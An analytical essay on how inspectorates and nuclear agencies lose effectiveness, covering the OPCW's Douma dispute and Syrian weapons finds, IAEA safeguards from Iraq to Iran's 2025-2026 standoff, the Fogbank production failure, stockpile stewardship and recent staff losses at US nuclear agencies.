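A veto can stop an investigation, but people can still read its earlier findings. If officials alter findings to please governments, outsiders can no longer tell which reports to believe. Critics accused the OPCW of altering its findings in this way over Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus where more than 40 people died on 7 April 2018. In March 2019 the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical there as a weapon, probably chlorine gas from two cylinders found in the town.

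Two inspectors dissented. Ian Henderson, an engineer, concluded in an assessment leaked in May 2019 that the cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which implied that rebels had staged the attack. Brendan Whelan, a chemist, had complained in June 2018 that a draft report misrepresented the evidence by overstating what the chemical traces showed and leaving out doubts about whether the victims' symptoms fitted chlorine.

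In February 2020, after an inquiry into the leaks, OPCW director-general Fernando Arias responded that Henderson had not belonged to the mission and had lacked much of its evidence, and that Whelan had left before most of the analysis was done. The mission had also consulted three outside experts on the damage to the cylinders and buildings, and their work supported its conclusion.

Arias's reply dealt more with the two men's roles than with their arguments. Bustani, long out of office, sided with the dissenters, and in October 2020 western members of the Security Council voted down a Russian proposal to let him address it. The OPCW would have done better to publish Henderson's assessment with a point-by-point answer.

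Later evidence favours the OPCW's conclusion. In January 2023 the OPCW team set up under the June 2018 decision found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people it had identified by name. The team considered and rejected the theory that rebels had staged the attack. Because the team worked for the OPCW, its report was not an independent check. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, medical workers from Douma told the news agency AFP that Syrian officials had pressed them in 2018 to deny that a chemical attack had taken place.

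The OPCW sends samples to designated laboratories in different countries, so its headquarters would find it hard to falsify a chemical result. It has no equally regular outside checks on judgements about falling cylinders or victims' symptoms, and both dissenters directed most of their criticism at those judgements. If inspectors could attach signed dissents to reports, readers could judge such disputes for themselves, but governments would quote the dissents against findings they disliked.

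### The OPCW in 2026

Syria declared 26 chemical weapons sites under Assad. In January 2026 a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 others might have been involved (United Nations, *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*). In May, with the new government's help, the OPCW found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons. In August it verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). Syria has also handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, and OPCW members have restored the rights they suspended in 2021.

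The member states that backed the June 2018 decision inferred from the attacks that Syria had not declared all its weapons. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Bassam Al-Sabbagh* (2018), Syria's ambassador called the decision politicised. The discoveries show that the inference was right, but they do not settle who carried out any particular attack.

Russia, a more powerful member, is now under suspicion. In November 2026 Ukraine published an investigation that accused Russian forces of using riot control agents, such as tear gas, on the battlefield, which the convention forbids. Britain said that OPCW staff had confirmed that the investigation's methods met their standards, and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible (UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). A year earlier, Britain had urged members not to elect Russia to the executive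 council, where Russia lost its seat in 2023. Keeping an accused state off the council makes sense while it is under investigation, but a state that cannot win a seat has less reason to cooperate or stay in the treaty.

Even a clear finding against Russia would have limited effect, because the OPCW is not a court and sends its reports to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto (Swissinfo's *Swiss becomes first woman to head chemical weapons body*). Governments can still use a finding to justify their own sanctions.

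### Organisations that survive without working

Member states can also neglect an organisation without attacking it, which can leave a body that still exists but does little. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray studied 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 and classed about 52% as alive, 38% as "zombies" and 10% as dead. A zombie still held meetings, but its members traded less with one another than a standard model predicted from factors such as their wealth and distance. Organisations were more likely to be alive if their staff could make decisions without the member states and if their headquarters were in a city where talented people wanted to live.

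The 38% figure is an unreliable count of organisations that do not work, because a model fitted to average trade will always have many countries below its prediction, whatever their trade organisation does. The sample also contains no inspectorates. Gray's result is useful mainly as a warning that regular meetings are weak evidence that an organisation works.

International organisations rarely die outright in any one year, but the risk adds up. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 had died. An organisation with a 1% chance of ending each year would have about a one in three chance of ending within 40 years.

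In *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) measures an organisation's activity by its meetings and output, and warns that neither proves effectiveness. She also argues that dormancy can be useful, because a quiet organisation keeps its legal powers, memory and contacts at low cost until governments need it again. The OPCW's work on Syria's stockpile is a fair example. For ten years under Assad, its staff could not establish what Syria was hiding, but they kept the case open, and when a new government let them in, they already had a list of places to visit.

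## The International Atomic Energy Agency from Iraq to Iran

Years before the OPCW struggled to find Syria's hidden chemical weapons, IAEA inspectors missed a nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. Iraq did some of the work in the 1980s at a site they visited about twice a year. Member states then gave the IAEA stronger powers, which helped it expose secret nuclear work in Iran. But since June 2025 Iran has kept inspectors away from a stock of uranium large enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

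### Checking what states declare

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The standard safeguards agreement of the early 1970s required each state to tell the IAEA how much uranium and plutonium it had and where. Inspectors compared these reports with the plants' records and measured samples of the material. Between visits, seals and cameras showed whether anyone had moved it.

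The auditors' main figure is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and measures 590 kg at the end. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is 10 kg, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb. But if the measurements are uncertain by 1% of the plutonium received, or 80 kg, the gap may be only measurement error.

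Inspectors can be more certain about material in sealed containers. If a store holds 1,000 cans of 1 kg each and someone has emptied eight, an inspector who opens 250 cans at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one empty one. Sampling the store gives her no chance of finding material in a building she doesn't know about.

### How Iraq hid its programme

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then began enriching uranium in secret. It relied mainly on electromagnetic separators, a technology the United States had largely abandoned after the Second World War. IAEA inspectors checked the research reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, the nuclear research centre near Baghdad. They could visit only agreed points, where they always found the fuel in place. Iraqi scientists worked on the weapons programme in other buildings at the same site.

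In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq secretly decided to make a bomb from its reactor fuel. Inspectors came in November and correctly reported that none of the fuel was missing. Allied bombing in January 1991 stopped the plan, which outsiders learned about only in 1995.

Intelligence services also missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme. American planners began the air war with two nuclear targets, and inspectors later found more than 20 sites. The IAEA already had the right to request a special inspection anywhere in a country, but it had never used it at an undeclared site and had little information about where to look. It allocated routine inspections mainly by the amount of declared material, so Canada, Japan and West Germany took up most of its effort.

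The IAEA's failure in Iraq lasted about ten years, but it involved little drift or decay. Governments had negotiated limits on inspections to protect their own nuclear industries from intrusion, and inspectors mostly did the narrow job those governments had given them.

### From correct declarations to complete ones

After Iraq, the IAEA's board of governors, the 35 states that supervise the agency between yearly conferences, confirmed that inspectors should check whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. In 1992 the board also asked states to submit the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. The old rule had required the design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when the plant could be nearly finished.

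North Korea tested the new approach almost at once. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but chemical analysis showed that it had probably done so several times. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites and showed the board American satellite photographs of them. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The inspectors had caught a false declaration, but they could not stop North Korea from testing a bomb in 2006.

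In 1997 the board approved a model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state could choose to sign. States that adopt it must also declare their uranium mines, their factories for centrifuge parts and their fuel research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at a nuclear site. They can also wipe surfaces to collect and analyse particles too small to see.

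Inspections in Iran in 2003 showed how well swab sampling could work. An exile group had revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz the year before, and inspectors wanted to visit a workshop in Tehran. Iran delayed them and renovated the building, but the swabs still picked up enriched uranium. Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges there.

Inspectors can never prove that a declaration is complete, but they can become more confident as they keep looking and find nothing. Suppose the IAEA thinks there is a 5% chance that a state has a hidden plant, and that a year of visits and swabs would have a one-in-five chance of finding it. After five clean years, the chance that the plant exists should fall to about 1.7%. If inspectors can visit only declared sites, those five years should hardly change the estimate.

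More than 140 states now have an Additional Protocol in force, but it is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol until early 2006 and again from 2016 to February 2021. Both times, inspectors lost the powers the protocol gave them when relations with the West worsened.

### Promotion and a frozen budget

The IAEA both promotes nuclear energy and checks for its misuse. A similar double role helped to end the US Atomic Energy Commission, but the conflict is milder at the IAEA because it does not license reactors. Much of its promotional work concerns cancer treatment, crops and water, which gives poorer members a reason to support an organisation whose inspections mostly serve other countries' security.

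The IAEA's two jobs, promoting nuclear power and checking that it isn't used for weapons, can still clash. In 2008 the agency was investigating whether a building Israel had bombed in Syria was a secret reactor, while also planning to help Syria study sites for a nuclear power station. Western governments objected, but the board let the study go ahead. The IAEA can also use its promotional work as leverage. In 2007 the board suspended 22 of the agency's 55 technical aid projects in Iran.

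Tight budgets have probably done more harm than the double mandate. From the mid-1980s until 2003, members barely increased the IAEA's regular budget after inflation, even though the agency had more nuclear material to check and had begun searching for hidden programmes. If the amount of material grew by 5% a year for 18 years while spending stayed level, spending per kilogram would fall by almost 60%. In 2003 members agreed to an increase, mostly for safeguards.

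Voluntary contributions fill part of the gap. The United States pays about a quarter of the regular budget and is the largest voluntary donor. When Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions, the IAEA estimated that monitoring the deal would cost about 9.2 million euros a year, and at first donations covered much of this. Donors can therefore decide which inspections get extra money. There is no good public evidence that any donor has bought a finding this way, but a government under inspection has reason to dislike the arrangement.

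### Does the IAEA treat like cases alike?

South Korea admitted in 2004, soon after its Additional Protocol took effect, that its scientists had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000, some of it to 77%, and had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982. The board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance. In September 2005 it did find Iran in non-compliance, by 22 votes to one with 12 abstentions.

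The Iranian case was more serious. Iran had concealed enrichment work for 18 years, was building a large plant, and had changed its story when inspectors found evidence against it. South Korea's uranium weighed less than a quarter of a gram, while the IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb. But both countries had broken the same duty to report nuclear material. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005, later argued that the board should have found South Korea in non-compliance too.

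The board had a suitable precedent in Libya, which gave up a secret weapons programme in December 2003. In March 2004 the board found Libya in non-compliance, praised its cooperation and reported it to the Security Council for information only. It could have treated South Korea the same way. Iran's complaint of unequal treatment is therefore partly right, but the inequality came from the board, where governments vote, and not from the inspectors, who had reported both cases.

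The IAEA's professional staff have also contradicted the agency's most powerful member. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States claimed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. On 7 March the director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that after 218 inspections at 141 sites the IAEA had found no evidence of this. He also said that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. An American-led search after the invasion confirmed that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

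Washington opposed a third term for ElBaradei but dropped its objection in 2005 because it found too little support. José Bustani had lost his job as head of the OPCW in 2002 after a similar quarrel with Washington. ElBaradei may have been safer because his findings on Iraq had already proved right.

His successor, Yukiya Amano, seemed closer to Washington. In a leaked 2009 cable, American diplomats reported that he was "solidly in the U.S. court" on every key strategic decision, including Iran. That is good evidence of his sympathies, but his later reports did not simply follow the American line. After President Trump left the Iran deal in 2018, Amano's inspectors kept reporting that Iran was observing its main limits, which undercut the American case.

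### Iran from May 2025 to November 2026

In November 2024 the board, urged by Western members, asked the director-general, Rafael Grossi, for a full assessment of Iran's past nuclear work. His report of 31 May 2025 found that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at several places. He also wrote that the IAEA had no credible sign that an organised secret programme of that kind was still going on.

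According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the war began. A bomb typically needs about 90%, but most of the work of getting there is already done at 60%. The main events since then are:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The board finds Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Iran declares a new enrichment plant at Isfahan |
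| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel attacks Iran, including nuclear sites. The United States bombs three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdraws its inspectors |
| 9 September 2025 | Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agree in Cairo on how inspections can resume |
| 20 November 2025 | The board demands information about the uranium. Iran ends the Cairo agreement the same day |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again, starting a longer war |
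| 9 September 2026 | The board reports Iran to the UN Security Council |
| 18–19 November 2026 | The board meets again without any agreement on access |

The Cairo agreement had some success. By November 2025 inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites, Grossi told the board (IAEA (2025)). Since the attacks of February 2026, the IAEA has reported inspections only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

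The September referral passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Niger voted against it, and describes Council action as unlikely because Russia and China have vetoes. After the 2006 referral, the Council ordered Iran to halt enrichment and then imposed sanctions. Those measures lapsed under the 2015 deal but came back into force in 2025, so a new referral could add little pressure even without a veto.

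### What a broken record means

The IAEA uses the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record of where nuclear material is, which it maintains with seals, cameras and visits. While the record is intact, an inspector who finds an unbroken seal can rely on the last measurement. Once the record is broken, she has to measure everything again and work out what happened during the gap.

The IAEA had verified 432.9 kg of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% and estimated the other 8 kg from the plants' operating records. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By mid-November 2026 they had missed about 17 checks. Satellite pictures from early 2026 showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but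 could not show what the vehicles carried.

Even if Iran reopened everything, inspectors might not be able to settle the question. Suppose they recovered 390 kg and Iran said the bombing had scattered or buried the rest. About 51 kg would be missing, and by the IAEA's measure, 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contains enough uranium-235 for one bomb. Inspectors could test the rubble for traces, but their estimate of how much uranium it contained might easily be wrong by more than a bomb's worth.

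Centrifuges are a harder problem, because in February 2021 inspectors lost access to the workshops that made them. Nobody outside Iran can say how many it could install in a hidden plant. The IAEA also does not know the exact location of the Isfahan enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day Israel attacked Iran. The IAEA usually limits staff to seven years, so some of those who knew the Iranian plants best may leave before inspectors return to them.

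According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the IAEA stated in its report of 13 November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. It did not find that Iran had done so. The IAEA has lacked oversight of most of Iran's nuclear programme since June 2025, as it did of Iraq's in the 1980s. But it can now tell governments that it does not know, whereas in 1990 it was reporting that all was well.

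### Iran's charge of bias

Iran's representatives argue that the attackers caused the lapse. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports that Ambassador Reza Najafi told the November board meeting that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect. Iran's mission in Vienna has called the board's resolutions legally flawed and accused the board of embracing "the aggressor as a member" (Al-Ahed News' *Iran Slams IAEA Board’s Flawed Resolutions*). Iranian media also complain that unfounded IAEA warnings preceded each round of attacks and that the IAEA has not condemned the attacks. Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* repeats these charges and reports that the three countries jointly demanded credible assurances against further attacks before inspections fully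 resume.

The suspicion is natural because the board's finding came one day before Israel's attack. But Israel could not have planned such a large campaign overnight, and Grossi's May report would have been a poor pretext for war, since he had found no sign of a continuing secret programme. When the attacks began, he told the board that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, and he cited resolutions in which the IAEA's members had said that such attacks violate international law. He criticised the attacks on principle without formally condemning the attackers.

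Iran has a stronger argument about how inspectors' information might be used. In November 2025 the board asked Grossi to report the locations of Iran's enriched uranium as well as its quantity. The United States, which had bombed Iranian sites five months earlier, sits on the board, so an accurate report would have shown it where to strike next. Confidentiality would have offered little protection, because news agencies usually obtain the IAEA's confidential reports on Iran within hours. In November 2026 Iran also protested against an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.

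The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that safeguards obligations are not negotiable. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they said that no technical or safety reason prevented inspectors from visiting the damaged sites, and that the IAEA's statute required the referral after the finding of June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in November they accused Iran of "stonewalling".

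Their claim about safety is doubtful while the war continues, but danger does not explain all of Iran's refusals. Inspectors worked at Bushehr in June and September 2026, although an attack that spring had damaged a structure about 350 metres from its reactor. Iran has also withheld written reports on the bombed sites, which inspectors could read without visiting Iran. In February the IAEA offered to examine the design of the new Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran, but Iran did not accept.

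The statute requires the board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but the board waited 15 months to do so this time and more than four months after its 2005 finding. Governments evidently treat the timing as a political choice. The agency's members also gave it rules for only one side's conduct. The board could find Iran in breach for keeping inspectors out, but it had no comparable procedure against the states whose bombs had driven the inspectors away. An inspectorate with such rules can seem biased to a country that has been attacked, even if all its measurements are fair.

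IAEA chief Grossi has called for "gradual, technical steps" that would let inspectors return, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Iran could begin with a written account of how much nuclear material it has, and the board could suspend its request for locations until the fighting stops. Inspectors could not verify this account from Vienna, but they could compare it with their last measurements and with what they found later.

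### A director-general running for another office

Grossi has been writing these reports while campaigning to become UN secretary-general, an office that falls vacant on 31 December 2026. His own country, Argentina, nominated him in late 2025. The Security Council chooses the candidate, and any of its five permanent members can veto the choice. Russia and China oppose the Western powers over Iran, so he needs the approval of both sides in the dispute he reports on.

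Grossi came fourth in the Council's tenth informal poll in November, with seven votes for and eight against. Three of the votes against came from permanent members, according to Mejor Informado's *Rafael Grossi avanza en su candidatura a la ONU tras votación* (2026), which cites Xinhua. Reuters' *Two Veto-Wielding Powers Reject Costa Rica's Grynspan as UN Chief in Poll* (2026) reported that two veto powers also opposed the front-runner, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica.

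Grossi needs support from both sides in his campaign, so he has no clear reason to favour one, but he does have a reason to choose words that offend neither. In the November report, the IAEA called its lack of information a serious proliferation concern and acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation. Both statements are accurate, but a candidate seeking votes from both sides might have written the same thing, so outsiders cannot tell whether the campaign influenced him. He could have avoided this doubt by leaving the Iran reports to a deputy when he became a candidate.

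## Ageing staff and lost knowledge

Under its seven-year limit, the IAEA deliberately gives up staff who know a country's plants. Other institutions lose skill unintentionally, through decay rather than drift, because their experienced staff age together and they don't train successors in time.

### How a cohort leaves

Guardian institutions tend to hire in bursts, when a disaster, a new law or a wave of applications brings in money. Suppose an agency hires 200 engineers a year for five years, each aged about 28, and then hires almost nobody because almost nobody leaves. For three decades its staff become more skilled each year. Then 200 retire every year, and after five years they are all gone. Even if the agency replaces each engineer on the day she leaves and so always has 1,000, by the end none of them will have worked there for more than five years.

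Training a successor may take more than five years. *Environmental Management brain drain grew worse in 2025, GAO finds* (Barber, 2026) reports that federal project directors at Hanford, a former plutonium site in Washington State, can take up to ten years to qualify for some of their work. Officials there said that someone with two to five years at the site could still count as a new hire. An agency with jobs like these has to start hiring successors about ten years before the retirements begin, and pay both generations at once. It must ask for that money when its staff are most experienced and its record is probably at its best, so a minister will see the least need for it.

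The work that trained the older generation may also have stopped. Engineers who joined the American nuclear regulator in the early 1970s learned by reviewing dozens of large reactors, and their successors had few to review. Weapons designers have had even less practice, because the United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. A designer who was 30 at the last test turned 64 in 2026.

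### What weapons designers know

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that written records cannot fully replace older staff. Some of what weapons designers know is tacit knowledge, which people pass on by practice and contact. They defined it as "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not explain how. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would have to go through something like the original invention.

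*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by Mackenzie and Spinardi, summarises the history of attempts to copy the first American bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the work top priority, but the copy took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer, even though several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

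The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks because, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged, much of the delay came from producing plutonium in a country that the war had devastated. The British case suggests that an organisation's knowledge is spread across many of its staff. Los Alamos needed several thousand people, so the few scientists who went home to Britain could have taken only part of the laboratory's knowledge with them. An agency that keeps only its two or three most famous experts may likewise lose most of its skill.

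MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. By then the laboratories had computer programs of up to a million lines for predicting how a weapon would behave, but the designers insisted that using them still required human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers in 1995, and the number was falling fast. Designers had an obvious interest in saying that a computer could not replace them. But a program's reliability depends on its users knowing when to distrust it, and it is hard to see how they could learn this without ever seeing it fail.

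MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that people prepared to take short cuts could still build a crude bomb fairly quickly. They argued that a sophisticated capability, the kind a weapons laboratory or a reactor regulator has to maintain, is difficult to recover.

Some scholars see the loss of this knowledge as useful. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the ways to make disarmament harder to reverse. But an inspectorate policing a disarmed world would need to preserve some of that knowledge so that its staff could recognise a weapons programme.

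### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry. The government made it in the 1980s and closed the production plant in the 1990s. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began planning to refurbish the W76 in 2000, it needed more Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that the agency had kept few records of the process, that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left, and that only a small pilot plant remained of the old facilities.

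The NNSA knew about the problem from the start and rated making Fogbank as one of the programme's highest risks. It planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process. Meanwhile, it would practise in the pilot plant and develop a substitute material that was easier to make.

The agency had three plans, to build a new Fogbank plant, use a pilot plant and develop a substitute material, and it carried out none of them properly. The new plant, at the Y-12 weapons factory in Tennessee, was the first manufacturing building there in 30 years. It started about a year late because of a dispute over which safety rules applied, and the manager of the W76 programme had no authority over its construction. The agency used the pilot plant until 2003, when it moved the money to other warheads, and resumed some of the work in 2004. It gave up on the substitute in 2000,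 partly because the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests, and partly because the agency was confident it could make Fogbank again, having done so before. The agency's own report on lessons from an earlier refurbishment described the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" as often wrong.

In March 2007 the NNSA found problems in the final batches. A crash effort by its laboratories and factories failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead arrived in September 2008, a year late. The Navy had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads while it waited. The agency spent $69 million on the consequences:

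| Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the production problems | $22 million |
| Developing a substitute after all | $23 million |
| Keeping the assembly plant in Texas on standby, including its technicians' skills | $24 million |

The total was about 2% of the $3.1 billion that the NNSA then expected the W76 programme to cost. It excludes the cost of the new plant, which the agency needed because it had dismantled the old one. GAO noted that the programme's delay almost exactly matched the delay in opening the plant. The loss of knowledge therefore did most of its harm by making two years of practice necessary, and poor management used up one of those years.

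Better records would have helped, but probably not enough, because the original makers may not always know which details matter. Staff in the pilot plant learned that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product, and they adjusted the process to meet the requirements. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* summed up Los Alamos's later article on recovering the process as "It's the impurity, stupid!" If the workers of the 1980s did not know that their product depended on an impurity, they would not have written it down.

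The agency and its critics disagreed about how serious the loss had been. An NNSA spokesman told reporters that the department had not lost its crucial skills, though he called keeping and training weapons scientists "an ongoing concern", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*. An official account published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation described the trouble as normal for any complex new production line, and the new Fogbank as at least as good as the old. Nuclear Watch, which opposes new warheads, complained that people had used the episode to argue for designing replacements, when the agency had only needed to give Fogbank production some priority.

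The recovery supports Nuclear Watch's point that money and attention can restore a lost skill. But the NNSA could test each batch and see that it was bad, an advantage many guardians lack. Nobody can test a regulator's judgement of earthquake risk in the same way. If the people who were good at it have left, their successors will still produce figures that look much like the old ones.

### Keeping judgement alive without tests

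Weapons scientists faced a similar problem once nuclear testing stopped. In its defence legislation for 1994, Congress ordered the Energy Department to develop a programme, later known as stockpile stewardship, that would use science to maintain the stockpile without tests. The laboratories obtained supercomputers to simulate weapons detonating, and built facilities for experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

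Stewardship is meant to preserve people's judgement as well as the weapons. When weapons were still tested, a designer predicted what a device would do, watched the result and learned from the difference. Under stewardship, she predicts the result of a smaller experiment, or uses a computer program to reconstruct a test from the 1960s, and compares her answer with the data. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, senior managers at Livermore and Los Alamos say the stockpile's reliability ultimately depends on expert judgement, and argue that stewardship builds and checks that judgement as testing once did. Others contest this, according to the essay.

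The anthropologist Gusterson (2005) described how the weapons scientists who stayed had turned to simulated testing and were trying to train a new generation to maintain devices it could not test. They also had to work out how to use modern physics to understand test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had long sat in filing cabinets. Even deciding to use a new epoxy in an ageing weapon could frighten a design team.

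MacKenzie and Spinardi's work suggests one criticism of stewardship, that a simulation teaches only what the people who wrote it already understood. A second is that old tests are a weak check on a program that was adjusted to match them. A laboratory can reduce this problem by hiding some old results from its younger scientists and asking them to predict them. Suppose a good designer has a 90% chance of getting each prediction right and a poor one has a 60% chance. The good designer then has about a 93% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right, and the poor one about 17%. The method works only while there are results that the newcomer has not seen and that nobody has used to adjust her program.

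Other critics think the laboratories attempt too much. If the aim is to look after existing warheads, as Nuclear Watch's title "Curating the Stockpile" implies, workers could remake old parts as exactly as possible, and designers would have fewer difficult judgements to make. Fogbank is mixed evidence for this view. The agency eventually remade the material, but it had trouble because exact copying turned out to need skills that nobody had kept.

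It is hard to measure how well stewardship has preserved judgement, because the laboratories whose judgement is in question are the ones assessing whether the weapons still work. Weapons scientists may sincerely believe that the programme has succeeded, and only a nuclear test could prove them wrong. Outsiders should therefore give more weight to blind predictions than to the laboratories' general assurances. This does not justify testing, since confidence in the stockpile is one consideration among several.

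### Staff losses from 2024 to 2026

American nuclear agencies have recently lost many experienced people at once, after the president froze hiring and encouraged civil servants to leave. Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined three of these agencies in 2026.

| Agency | Earlier staff | Later staff | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 2,957 (July 2024) | 2,477 (June 2026) | 16% |
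| National Nuclear Security Administration | 1,991 (late 2024) | 1,755 (early 2026) | 12% |
| Energy Department's clean-up office | 1,272 (fiscal year 2023) | 856 (September 2025) | 33% |

These figures cover only federal employees. The NNSA's staff oversee about 70,000 contractor employees, including the scientists at the weapons laboratories, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*. The agency's staff losses are therefore weak evidence about whether the country can still design a warhead, but they affect whether the government can tell if its contractors are doing the work well, at a time when the agency has its largest workload since the Cold War. The NNSA began rebuilding its workforce in 2024, but in 2025 it halted its workforce planning and hired very few people. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026)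 reports a further GAO finding that staff cuts had led the government to reduce its oversight of nuclear material security.

GAO's *Nuclear Power* found that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 people, mostly through voluntary retirement. In the NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026), its head of personnel, Jennifer Golder, told the commissioners that 510 permanent staff had left between January 2025 and mid-April 2026. Of these, 67% had retired, many of them with long service and deep knowledge. She said the departure of so many senior leaders had created a "knowledge vacuum".

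When older staff leave first, an agency loses a larger share of its experience than of its staff. Suppose 250 of an agency's 1,000 staff average 28 years' experience and the other 750 average 10. If 160 people leave, two-thirds of them from the older group, the agency loses 16% of its staff but about 24% of its years of experience. FedScoop reported that NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators the NRC would replace its most senior people with "interns and fellows". It also reported that the White House's 2027 budget proposal would remove another 196 posts.

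Congress anticipated part of the problem in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which gave the NRC new powers to hire people directly, set pay more flexibly and award bonuses. By July 2026 the agency had used only the last, paying $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people. Officials told GAO that they first needed to finish a reorganisation and an inventory of the agency's skills, which depended on a planning tool that they had delayed several times. This order is reasonable when staff numbers are stable, but when people are retiring, the agency can lose reviewers before the inventory shows that it needs them.

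The NRC was also slow to find out what its staff could do. In 2017 GAO recommended that the agency track employees' skills systematically and set workforce goals beyond the two-year budget cycle. Golder told the commissioners that only two years earlier the NRC could not tell who across the agency had completed a given technical qualification. It has since put the records for more than 80 qualification programmes in one place.

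Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion piece that defends the cuts, quotes GAO's finding that most of the stakeholders and NRC officials it interviewed "were not concerned" about the agency's ability to ensure safety or to review applications on time. The piece also points out that the NRC dismissed only four people, and that it had about 4,000 staff in 2010 and still took nearly four years to license two reactors at Vogtle. In September 2026 the NRC approved construction of a new small reactor after 14 months, four months ahead of schedule.

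Those interviewed know the agency well, so their opinion deserves some weight. But NRC officials were partly judging themselves, and companies with applications under review notice delays sooner than missed faults. Either better methods or less scrutiny could explain the fast approval. NRC officials estimated that new efficiencies could save about 300 posts. Even if they are right, the agency would still be about 180 posts short of its 2024 strength, and it expects many more applications. GAO considered it too soon to assess whether the new methods had made up for the losses.

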